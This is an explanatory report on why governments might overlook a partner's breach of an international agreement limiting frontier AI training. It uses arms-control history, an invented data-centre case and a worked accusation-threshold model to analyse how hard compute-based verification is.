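# Why governments might overlook a partner's violation of an AI agreement

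## What it means to overlook a violation, and where AI agreements stand

A government overlooks a treaty violation when it has evidence that another party has broken the agreement but says nothing, delays speaking up, or says less than it believes. Arms control specialists have worried about this since the early Cold War. The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed that states agree to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and parties could violate such an agreement.

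In a hypothetical case, two governments have signed a treaty that obliges each to declare any large training run, the weeks-long computation that produces an AI model. In the treaty's second year, one government's intelligence service reports that a data centre on the partner's territory has drawn about 70 megawatts continuously for ten weeks. The partner has declared nothing there. The analysts put the probability of an undeclared training run at 70 per cent, but the company that owns the site says it is renting out computing power to ordinary customers. Ministers who receive the report can ask the partner in private, go to the treaty's joint commission, brief a newspaper or make a public charge. They can also wait for better evidence, but the run may well finish before they have said anything.

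### Four steps

People speak of catching a treaty violator as if it were a single act, but it takes at least four.

- **Detecting** means picking up signs, such as the power draw or a satellite image.
- **Judging** means deciding whether the signs amount to a breach. Part of that is a question of fact (was it a training run?) and part is a question of law (was it large enough to count, and does the state answer for what the company did?).
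- **Accusing** means stating officially, in public or to other governments, that the partner has broken the agreement.
- **Responding** means doing something about it: imposing sanctions, say, or matching the forbidden activity, or leaving the treaty.

A government overlooks a violation when it has the evidence but does not accuse its partner. If its analysts honestly find the evidence too thin, it has not overlooked anything. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because a minister who would rather not accuse can always ask for another month of analysis. The steps also don't have to come in order. A government could respond without making an accusation, for example by saying nothing about the 70 megawatts and starting a secret training run of its own.

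### Iklé's question

In January 1961, while governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Most of the debate was about whether seismographs and inspectors could catch a secret explosion. Iklé thought this left out the more important half of the problem, which was what would happen after a violation was detected. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, his 1960 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, argues that the risk of detection will deter a potential violator only if he fears that the consequences will outweigh what he gains by cheating.

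Better monitoring cannot make up for a low chance that the victim will penalize a violation. Let G be the gain from cheating, d the chance of detection, r the chance that a detected violation leads to a real penalty, and C the violator's loss from that penalty. Roughly, a government gains from cheating when G is greater than d × r × C. Suppose G is 10, C is 40, d is 0.9 and r is only 0.2. The expected penalty is 7.2, so the government cheats. Perfect detection raises the expected penalty only to 8, and the government still cheats. If detection stays at 0.9 but r rises to 0.3, the expected penalty is 10.8, which is enough to deter it.

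In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) summarises Iklé's assessment of the consequences a violator might face. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget a violation. Economic and political sanctions might worry a cautious violator but would worry an adventurous one less. If military measures only restored the position before the treaty, a violator who was caught would be no worse off than if he had never signed, and one who was not caught would be better off. Only measures that went further would deter violations, and those required the injured country to pay for more arms and risk a sharper military competition.

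Iklé thought sanctions would be hard to sustain because the injured party might not want to jeopardise "long-term policies which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". Such a government would be overlooking the violation, since it knows about it but puts other policies first. Most of the consequences on his list also depend on someone making the violation public. World opinion cannot react to a breach that people have not heard of, and a government will struggle to explain sanctions for an offence it has not named. The main exception is rearmament, which the injured party can carry out quietly.

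Roberts, then an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, reread the article forty years later to see whether its pessimism had held up. He counted nine changes since 1961, several of them encouraging. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, treaties had gained their own commissions and inspectorates, and the UN Security Council had become the final judge of violations. But the line between permitted and forbidden activity had become less clear. A nuclear test either happens or does not, whereas a biological laboratory may be doing lawful defensive work or unlawful offensive work, and some banned activities might take place in private facilities. Violations had also come to matter more to some parties than to others. Middle Eastern parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, showed little interest in North Korea's breach of it.

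Roberts found problems at more than one of the four steps. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to persuade its allies, many of whom concluded that Washington had muddled its evidence. In the 1990s, Iraq and North Korea were accused forcefully enough, but the response collapsed. Roberts also noticed that governments sometimes find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to act on it. He concluded that the context had changed fundamentally but the problem "hardly at all". He found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance, apart from those where the regime had changed.

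Roberts confidently treated renewed Iraqi weapons work as a present danger, but the US-led invasion two years later turned up no stockpiles of the kind Washington had alleged. A government that hesitates to accuse may be avoiding its duty, but it may also be right to hesitate.

### Between silence and a public charge

Ministers in the invented case have several intermediate options, which differ in who hears the complaint and how easily the government can withdraw it.

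In a private protest, a government's ambassador delivers a note to the partner alone, so the partner can stop the training run without public embarrassment. The note is an accusation if it states that a violation has occurred, but not if it only asks for an explanation. Either way, the partner learns something about what the government's intelligence service can detect.

Referring a complaint to a treaty commission puts it on record with a body set up to hear it. The US-Soviet agreements of 1972 on strategic arms set up the first prominent one, the Standing Consultative Commission, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles created a modified version. Such a forum can settle honest misunderstandings, but complaints can also languish there without being resolved. Roberts recalls that Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which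 Soviet violations have been continuously swept". Weinberger was a critic of arms control as then practised, so his remark is better evidence that the commission was distrusted than that it buried violations.

In an authorised leak, an official tells a reporter about the data centre with the government's approval, but the story doesn't name the government as its source. Ministers can watch how the partner and the markets react, and disown the story if the reaction is bad. The partner can also ignore the story because it is unattributed. With softened wording, the government speaks officially, but it only expresses "concern", or says an activity is hard to reconcile with the treaty, when its analysts have told it that a breach is probable. This keeps the issue open without committing anyone to a response. It is also a form of overlooking, and probably the hardest to spot, because the government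 appears to have spoken out about the breach.

A government's choice among these depends partly on its accusation threshold, which is how sure it must be of a violation before accusing its partner would harm it less than staying silent.

### What an AI agreement would cover

Current AI models consist of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers start with random values, feed the model text and other data, and adjust the parameters a little after each batch to improve the model's predictions. This process is called a training run, and for a frontier model it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. "Compute" is the usual word for both the chips and the processing they do, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations.

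Compute appeals to treaty designers because they can count it, at least roughly. A powerful AI chip of the mid-2020s draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the invented data centre's 70 megawatts can run some 50,000 of them. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site can perform around 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in ten weeks (about 6 million seconds). If the treaty requires a declaration above 10²⁶ operations, a training run that used every chip for the full ten weeks would exceed that threshold. But if half of the chips were serving customers throughout, the run would come to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the partner would have had nothing to declare.

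A treaty could use such figures to set a threshold above which states must declare each training run, with its place, size and dates. The typical violation would then be an undeclared run. A treaty could also cap the size of any single run, or the total compute a country may devote to training. A state could cheat by exceeding the cap or by splitting one run into pieces that look small. To check compliance with either rule, inspectors might count chips, compare a data centre's logs with its declarations, or visit a site at short notice. Refusing a visit would also be a violation, and would be easier to prove than a secret run.

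### What the United States and China have agreed

None of this is in force anywhere. The two countries with the strongest AI industries have got as far as talking.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the two countries' summit of September 2026, still counted this as their only concrete understanding on AI, and noted that the Geneva talks had not continued after the change of administration in Washington. Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental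 dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi came to Washington in September. Trump said beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The outcome was modest. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's own name for AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give the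 other.

The US and China also seem to want different things from the talks. Xi spoke of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios would presumably see inspections of data centres as a step in that direction.

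Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told journalists at the White House that he and Xi would work out joint guardrails, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). The more specific phrase "minimum guardrails" is less well sourced. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a second-hand account, attributes it to an NBC interview in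 which Trump added that the two had not gone into the definition.

The Chinese version, a Xinhua text republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions no agreement on military AI and no guardrails. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) observed nine days later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

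At the start of December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue, an incident channel and some statements about human control. They have no binding limits on training runs or compute, and no inspectors. If Beijing suspected a huge secret training run in the United States, it could raise the matter but could not call the run a violation, because the United States has not promised to refrain from such runs. Even the understanding on military AI would be hard to enforce while only one party describes it as an agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

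### Forecasting from other cases

No government has yet faced the choice in the invented case, so any account of how one would behave is a forecast based on theory, the record of other treaties, and how governments enforced their rules on AI chip sales in 2025 and 2026. Those sources suggest five reasons a government might stay silent: computing facilities with both permitted and forbidden uses produce ambiguous evidence; private firms give the violator deniability; the accuser may have money at stake in the relationship; it may fear that an accusation would start a race; and its leaders may have staked their reputations on the deal. The analogies are imperfect in important ways. Iklé was thinking about explosions, which are easier to define than training runs. Chip rules are national laws, so a government that doesn't enforce them has failed to carry out its own policy but has not necessarily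 spared a treaty partner.

The forecast also has to cover violations by the United States, as well as those by its partners. American writing on treaty compliance tends to cast the United States as the country that detects cheating and another country as the cheat. Roberts noted that few people in Washington realised how many of its treaty partners, including European allies, worried about American compliance. The United States had been formally in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than two years because it had failed to pass the laws the treaty required. The data centre in the invented case could as easily be in Texas as in Inner Mongolia, and the ministers deciding what to say about it could be in Beijing, or in London with an ally as the suspect.

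## How a government weighs accusing a partner against staying silent

Ministers in any of these governments would have two unattractive options. If they accuse the partner, they may be wrong, or they may be right and ignored. If they stay silent, the violation continues, and the public may later learn that they knew. This section compares the options with a short original calculation. Its numbers are invented, so the comparison is theoretical, and the record of arms control is used mainly to show that these drawbacks are real.

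The calculation extends a rule from O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991). A government can accuse a guilty partner or an innocent one, or it can leave either alone. Under O'Neill's rule, it assigns a value to each of these four outcomes, weights the values by the probability of guilt, and accuses if accusing has the higher expected value. The calculation here splits those values into smaller parts.

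| Term | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the violation is real | 0.7 in the invented case |
| B | Value of reversing the violation | 100 |
| r | Chance that an accusation reverses it | 0.4 |
| F | Cost of a false accusation | 20 |
| K | Cost of any accusation, true or false | 10 |
| L | Loss if a true accusation fails and others start racing | 30 |
| e | Chance that silence about a real violation later comes out | 0.5 |
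| X | Cost to the government if it does | 20 |

(In the earlier inequality about Iklé's argument, r stood for the chance of a penalty. From here on it has the meaning in the table.)

### Deriving the threshold

Accusing an innocent partner costs F + K, and leaving one alone costs nothing. If the partner is guilty, an accusation gains B with probability r and loses L with probability 1 − r, and the accuser pays K either way. Silence about a guilty partner costs eX on average. The expected values are therefore:

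Accuse: p[rB − (1 − r)L] − (1 − p)F − K

Stay silent: −peX

The government should accuse when the first is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to:

p(rB + eX) ≥ (1 − p)F + K + p(1 − r)L

The left side is what an accusation can be expected to gain, counting the scandal it avoids. The right side is what it can be expected to cost. Collecting the terms in p gives pD ≥ F + K, where D = rB + eX + F − (1 − r)L. If D is positive, dividing by it gives the accusation threshold:

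p* = (F + K) / D

In the baseline, rB is 40, eX is 10, F is 20 and (1 − r)L is 18, so D is 52 and p* is 30/52, or about 0.58. The ministers whose analysts reported a 70 per cent probability are above this threshold and should accuse. At p = 0.7, both options have a negative expected value, but accusing loses less, at −0.6 compared with −7 for silence.

### Where the terms come from

The probability p depends partly on what the government believed before the evidence arrived. Suppose a partner that is secretly training a model is seven times as likely to show ten weeks of heavy power use as one that isn't. An analyst who began with a 25 per cent suspicion (odds of 1 to 3) moves to odds of 7 to 3, or 70 per cent. A colleague who began at 10 per cent moves only to 44 per cent. With a threshold of 0.58, only the first would accuse the partner. O'Neill stresses that both can be reasoning correctly.

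The historical record gives the least reason for optimism about r. Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime, so 0.4 looks high.

False accusations make later ones less credible. Besides "Yellow Rain", Roberts cites the pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed after the attacks on its embassies in Africa. The Clinton administration apparently never persuaded critics that the plant had been involved in weapons work. He writes that many friendly governments came to regard American evidence as chronically unreliable.

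K is the harm an accuser suffers even when the charge is true, such as lost trade or a diplomatic quarrel. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests what else K might include. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site in another member's territory, but nobody did in the treaty's first five years, according to Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty but was evidently unwilling to have inspectors test the charge. Tucker expected politics, the need to protect intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory inspection to influence any request.

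L arises because every other party learns from a public accusation that someone is cheating. If the cheating then continues, they may decide to cheat too. Roberts similarly feared that if Iraq and North Korea openly deployed forbidden weapons over international objections, other states might leave the treaties, or formally stay in them while starting secret programmes. Silence avoids this loss as long as the others don't find out. If they do, the damage counts as part of X.

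The last two terms depend on the political system. SIPRI's 1985 chapter *The politics of verification* describes leaks as a standard part of American politics and warns that secrecy about monitoring invites charges of a cover-up. Soviet leaders faced no comparable demand for information from their public. For a government with nothing to fear from exposure, eX is zero and the baseline threshold rises from 0.58 to 0.71. Ministers with a 70 per cent estimate would then stay silent because they would fall just below the threshold.

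### When no certainty is enough

If p* exceeds 1, the government stays silent even when it is sure of the violation, because no probability can be that high. This happens when K is larger than rB + eX − (1 − r)L, which is 32 in the baseline. It can also happen when r falls. At r = 0.2, for example, D drops to 26 and p* rises to 1.15. Delay alone might lower r enough to push p* above 1, because a finished model is harder to undo than a training run in progress. Ministers who ask for another month of analysis may therefore get better evidence only after it can no longer justify an accusation.

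If D is zero or negative, the formula for p* no longer applies, but the government still stays silent because pD can never reach F + K. With the other values at baseline, D falls below zero once L passes about 117. When D is negative, stronger evidence makes accusing less attractive, because the surer the government is of the violation, the more it expects a failed accusation to reveal real cheating that others could copy.

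Unlike the other harms, the harm from a false accusation (F) arises only if the partner is innocent. Raising F from 20 to 100 lifts the baseline threshold to 0.83, but no increase in F alone will take it past 1. Better evidence can therefore reassure a government that is afraid of being wrong, but not one that is afraid of losing trade or starting a race.

The five reasons for silence act on different terms:

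- **Ambiguous evidence** from dual-use computing facilities holds p down. It also lowers r, because other governments can easily ignore a doubtful charge.
- **Private firms** hold p down as well, since the accuser must show that the state was responsible for the run. They raise F if the accuser blames a government for something a company did alone.
- **Commercial ties** raise K.
- **Fear of a race** raises L.
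- **A leader's investment in the deal** raises K, because an accusation amounts to announcing that the deal has failed. It also gives the leader a motive to prefer low estimates of p.

### What the violator can expect

A government planning a secret training run has to guess whether its partner would accuse it if the run were detected. Let G be its gain from cheating, d the chance of detection, and a the chance that detection leads to an accusation. If only an accusation brings a penalty, cheating brings an expected loss once the penalty exceeds G/(da). With d at 0.8 and a certain accusation, the penalty must exceed 1.25G. If a is only 0.3, it must exceed about 4.2G. Perfect detection would lower that threshold to about 3.3G, while doubling a to 0.6 instead would lower it to about 2.1G.

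False accusations weaken deterrence too, because a partner who expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. Weissenberger (1991) accounts for this in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* by having the potential violator compare the expected value of complying with that of violating. Suppose a violator has a 24 per cent chance of being penalised and an honest partner has a 4 per cent chance of suffering the same penalty. If G is the gain from violating, the penalty has to exceed G/(0.24 − 0.04), or 5G, to deter a violation. Without false accusations, it would have to exceed only about 4.2G. The calculation matters only for partners who can be deterred, whom Weissenberger separates from those who would comply regardless and those who would violate regardless.

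In his basic model, a government automatically challenges its partner when a measurement is suspicious enough. He concedes that the government must credibly commit to doing this, since once its threats have worked, it would be tempted to stop challenging anyone. O'Neill similarly sees that a government would benefit from binding itself in advance to accuse at a certain level of evidence, but may do better when the evidence arrives by keeping quiet and preserving the treaty. Unless something forces the government to speak, its partner has little reason to believe the threat.

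Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on d. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the monitoring measures in eight proposals, but assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts enforcement outside its scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists enforcement, ambiguous findings and attribution among the broader challenges, and suggests that they may be manageable. It also observes that a rational violator will choose the route least likely to get it caught, so d for the whole system is roughly the detection rate of its weakest check.

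*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause frontier AI and finds that a 32 per cent chance of timely detection can be enough to deter a secret advance. In its illustrative example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, an unanswered secret advance is worth 3.2, and an advance that the rival detects and answers by restarting its own programme is worth 1.0. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, cheating and complying are therefore worth about the same.

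But Gan assumes that every finding is truthful and public, and that the injured country responds whenever it benefits from doing so. No government in the model has to decide whether to reveal what it knows. If only 30 per cent of findings led to a response, cheating would be worth 0.7 × 3.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 2.54 even if it were always detected. That is slightly more than complying, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

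### Limits of the calculation

Ministries within a government can disagree about whether to accuse a partner. Roberts remarks that there sometimes seems to be more cooperation across governments than within them. A trade ministry that puts K at 30 would have a threshold of 0.96, while a defence ministry that puts B at 150 would have one of 0.42. Given the same 70 per cent estimate, the trade ministry would recommend staying silent and the defence ministry would recommend an accusation, so the outcome would depend on which had more influence over the leader.

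Leaders can also influence the estimate. According to SIPRI's chapter, Henry Kissinger, as Richard Nixon's national security adviser, pressed intelligence analysts for figures that would help him in the strategic arms talks with Moscow. One former staff member, assigned to project how many missile submarines the Soviet Union could build, recalled having to arrange the projections so that Moscow's proposals fell near the middle. A leader who wants to avoid accusing a partner can similarly ask for a lower p, which is less awkward than admitting that K is too high.

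The calculation also treats p as independent of the monitoring system, but O'Neill shows that it isn't. In one of his examples, an improved detector catches 76 per cent of violations instead of 30 per cent, and gives false alarms 10 per cent of the time instead of 20. Because the partner knows this, the probability that it cheats falls from 53 to 12 per cent. Cheating is then so unlikely that when the improved detector signals a violation, the observer is only 50 per cent sure that one occurred, compared with 63 per cent before. A better inspection system for AI could likewise leave ministers less certain that an alarm meant a violation.

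The numbers have no value as forecasts. O'Neill specified his own model more carefully and still said it was not meant to produce numerical predictions. *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2019) recommends a "judicious" use of decision theory in a field where uncertainty affects the practitioners themselves.

Finally, a government can complain in private, which changes most of the drawbacks of accusing a partner. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how members of the Chemical Weapons Convention weigh the political consequences of formal procedures against those of informal ones. When many members were late with declarations and national laws, the organisation that runs the treaty avoided the label "non-compliance" so as not to create animosity, and offered help. These were administrative failures, which are much easier to admit than a secret training run.

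Still, suppose a private accusation over the data centre lowered K to 3, and F and L to 5 each, because few people would hear of it. Suppose it also lowered r to 0.2, because the partner would feel less pressure. The threshold would fall to 0.26, or to 0.38 if accusing the partner privately gave ministers no protection against a later claim of cover-up. The analyst who put the probability at 44 per cent would oppose a public accusation but support a private one, and the government would appear to outsiders to have stayed silent.

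## Ambiguous evidence from computing facilities that serve many purposes

When an analyst puts the chance of cheating at only 44 per cent, it is usually because the evidence fits an innocent explanation nearly as well as a guilty one. This would happen often with AI, because a state's secret training run would use the same equipment its companies already use to serve customers. The evidence on this point comes from theory, Cold War arms control, and technical studies of monitoring systems that nobody has built yet.

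### Why the signs are hard to read

A satellite photograph of the data centre that has drawn 70 megawatts for ten weeks shows its halls, cooling plant and substation, from which analysts can estimate roughly how many chips the site could hold. The power draw suggests that most of the chips are busy, and shipping records or an informant might reveal which chips they are. But a treaty on training runs limits what the chips may compute, and customers' queries, a permitted research project and a forbidden run can all keep 50,000 chips busy.

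Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that computing hardware does not reveal its task, because any suitable chip can carry out a given computation. Even with plenty of data on how the hardware is running, and with nobody hiding anything, an observer would struggle to classify the work reliably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise rates it as difficult to identify a chip's activity from measurements such as power use if the operator is a well-resourced state that wants to deceive.

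A developer can also spread one training run over several data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that this reduces efficiency only slightly, partly because the assumption makes their task harder, but they also note that Google has already trained a Gemini model this way. If training had to happen in one place, an enormous data centre would itself be a sign of it, since few would pay for one without a pressing reason. If training is spread out, an investigator has to show that jobs at different sites, perhaps run by different firms in different countries, belong to the same model.

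Better algorithms can also undermine a treaty's compute threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and improved methods halve the compute needed for a given model each year. After two years, a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations produces what once took 10²⁶. A developer who does this breaks no rule, but the treaty no longer does what its parties wanted. They could lower the threshold, but many more data centres can reach the lower figure, so inspectors would have to examine more sites that are busy for innocent reasons.

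Developers can improve a finished model without a new training run by letting it use more computation on each answer, a technique called inference scaling. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that this can add capabilities that a limit on training would not cover. From outside, inference scaling looks like a busy commercial service, and the facility may well be running one.

### Distinguishability and integration

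The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe theorize that two features of a technology explain why some technologies are harder than others to bring under a treaty. Calling a technology "dual-use" explains little, because nearly all military technology has civilian counterparts.

**Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions are developed differently, whether armed forces deploy it in recognisable ways, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating. Under an AI agreement, the observer would have to tell permitted use from forbidden use, and both might be commercial.

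**Integration** is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology. It tends to rise as people find more uses for the technology and each extra unit gets cheaper. When integration is high, an inspector checking one thing can learn about many others. For example, someone looking for armed drones in a civilian factory might also see trade secrets and the country's capacity to build military drones in wartime.

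The concern about inspectors builds on Coe and Vaynman's work on why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises it, states need enough transparency to judge whether a rival is complying, but the same access can expose the inspected state's weaknesses, which the other side could exploit in a later crisis. The superpowers disagreed about inspections from the start. According to SIPRI's 1985 chapter, Washington thought promises to disarm were empty without controls, while Moscow thought inspection without disarmament was espionage.

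Vaynman and Volpe's two features give four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: states can check compliance without learning much else. Examples: long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Inspections could reveal too much, but states can often check from a distance. Examples: warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need close inspections but can usually tolerate them. Examples: nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone": states need close inspections and cannot tolerate them. Examples: drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

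The theory has been tested on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, counted as 29 cases because some changed over time. Five cases fall in the dead zone, where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. These produced only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. States reached many agreements on the 16 cases that are widely used but easy to tell apart, often relying on their own intelligence gathering instead of inspectors. Results were mixed for the six cases that are hard to tell apart but have few uses. Nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons came under treaties, while early long-range rockets did not.

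A technology can become easier to monitor over time, as rockets did. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed limits on missiles.

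A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Three rounds of talks on such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The data set cannot settle the question for AI. It covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them but excludes components such as microprocessors, and therefore AI chips. Five cases is also a small sample, and worsening relations between the superpowers may explain some of the failures. More importantly, the theory predicts whether states can agree on limits, not whether they will accuse each other of violations afterwards. It is only indirectly relevant to accusations, because states that want an agreement but will not accept close inspection may sign one with weak checks, which produce ambiguous evidence.

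The Biological Weapons Convention shows how long such doubt can last. An anthrax epidemic broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, four years after the convention took effect. According to Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, the outbreak remained a mystery until the political climate eased and information flowed more freely. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

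### Where AI compute falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any difference hidden in source code that governments will not want to reveal. They suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess, though other states could then respond only after the harm had occurred.

Their forecast mainly concerns AI systems built into weapons and products, and training compute is a narrower target. Daley thinks training compute "sits uneasily" between missiles and biotechnology. Like a missile silo, a training cluster is a large physical installation, and it depends on power, cooling and a concentrated supply chain. But a cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis or military programmes, just as a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.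 To check whether a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might need to see the chip inventory, the network traffic and the workload itself. That access could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its compute and which sites do national security work.

Comparing compute to missiles works well enough for finding a computing facility. But whether a partner has cheated depends on what the chips are doing, and checking that is much more like monitoring biotechnology, at least with the equipment now installed.

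Daley draws three warnings from arms control. The first, from Coe and Vaynman, is that access reveals secrets as well as compliance. The second is that better monitoring can mean better spying. Software that spots a forbidden run could also infer a laboratory's research schedule from harmless-looking compliance data, and a rival could store the data for more capable systems to analyse later. The third is that governments make a political decision about how much verification is adequate.

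Daley argues that in AI these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Its partner's politicians then demand more access, which renews the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. He presents this as a diagnosis and doesn't claim to show that a bargain between Washington and Beijing is possible.

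### How far weak evidence can move an estimate

Suppose that 10 of every 100 data centres like the one in the invented case host a hidden, forbidden run. Long, heavy power use occurs at 9 of those 10, but also at 27 of the other 90. The pattern is therefore three times as likely at a site with a forbidden run (90 per cent against 30 per cent). Of the 36 sites that show it, 9 have a forbidden run, so an analyst who sees the pattern should raise the estimated probability of one from 10 per cent to 25 per cent.

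Odds make it easier to add further evidence:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if cheating ÷ chance of the evidence if complying)

The analyst starts at odds of 1 to 9 and moves to 3 to 9, which is the same 25 per cent. A second, independent finding of equal strength raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent, still below the baseline accusation threshold of 0.58. A single finding that is thirty times as likely under cheating as under compliance gives 30 to 9, or 77 per cent, well above the threshold. To cross the threshold from a 10 per cent prior, the combined evidence must be a little over 12 times as likely under cheating as under compliance.

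A third independent finding of the weaker kind would also be enough, raising the estimate to 75 per cent. But independent findings are hard to get. A thermal image and a power reading both show mainly that the site is busy, so someone who has seen one learns little from the other. If the thermal image multiplies the odds by only 1.2, the estimate rises from 25 to 29 per cent rather than to 50.

More sensitive instruments would help only a little. If they detected the power pattern at all 10 cheating sites instead of 9, the estimated probability that a site with the pattern is cheating would rise only from 25 to 27 per cent, because 27 honest sites also show it. The analyst needs evidence that honest sites seldom produce, such as authenticated chip logs that contradict the operator's declaration, and distinguishability is low when such evidence is scarce.

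The analysts in the invented case started from a 25 per cent probability of cheating. If the power record was only three times as likely under cheating as under compliance, rather than seven times, they should have reported 50 per cent instead of 70, and the ministers would not have met the threshold.

### Who decides what counts as enough

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. The number mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but no seismologist had derived either figure. Daley describes both as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty agreed later that year did not cover underground tests.

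Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999), which covers the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, argues that technical evidence narrows the plausible answers, since instruments have detection limits and known rates of false alarm, but somebody still has to decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Gallagher finds that the assumptions behind US policy shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements, and that the end of the Cold War did not settle how much verification was appropriate.

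Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80 per cent of a country's computing hardware, and ask how worried its partner in an AI agreement should be about the other 20 per cent. They say the answer depends on what the agreement is for. They also recall that Secretary of State George Shultz defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by telling Congress that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

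As a result, opponents of an agreement can exaggerate the doubt. During the test-ban debates, experts knew that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. Whether a country could do this undetected depended on geology, construction and other signs it might leave. Opponents could assume the conditions that made cheating easiest, then argue that any remaining possibility of it was reason enough to reject a ban. *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1993 article in *Science & Global Security*, accuses opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties in US monitoring and then treating them as a fatal flaw. The article clearly favours a ban, but the tactic it describes would work just as well against a limit on compute.

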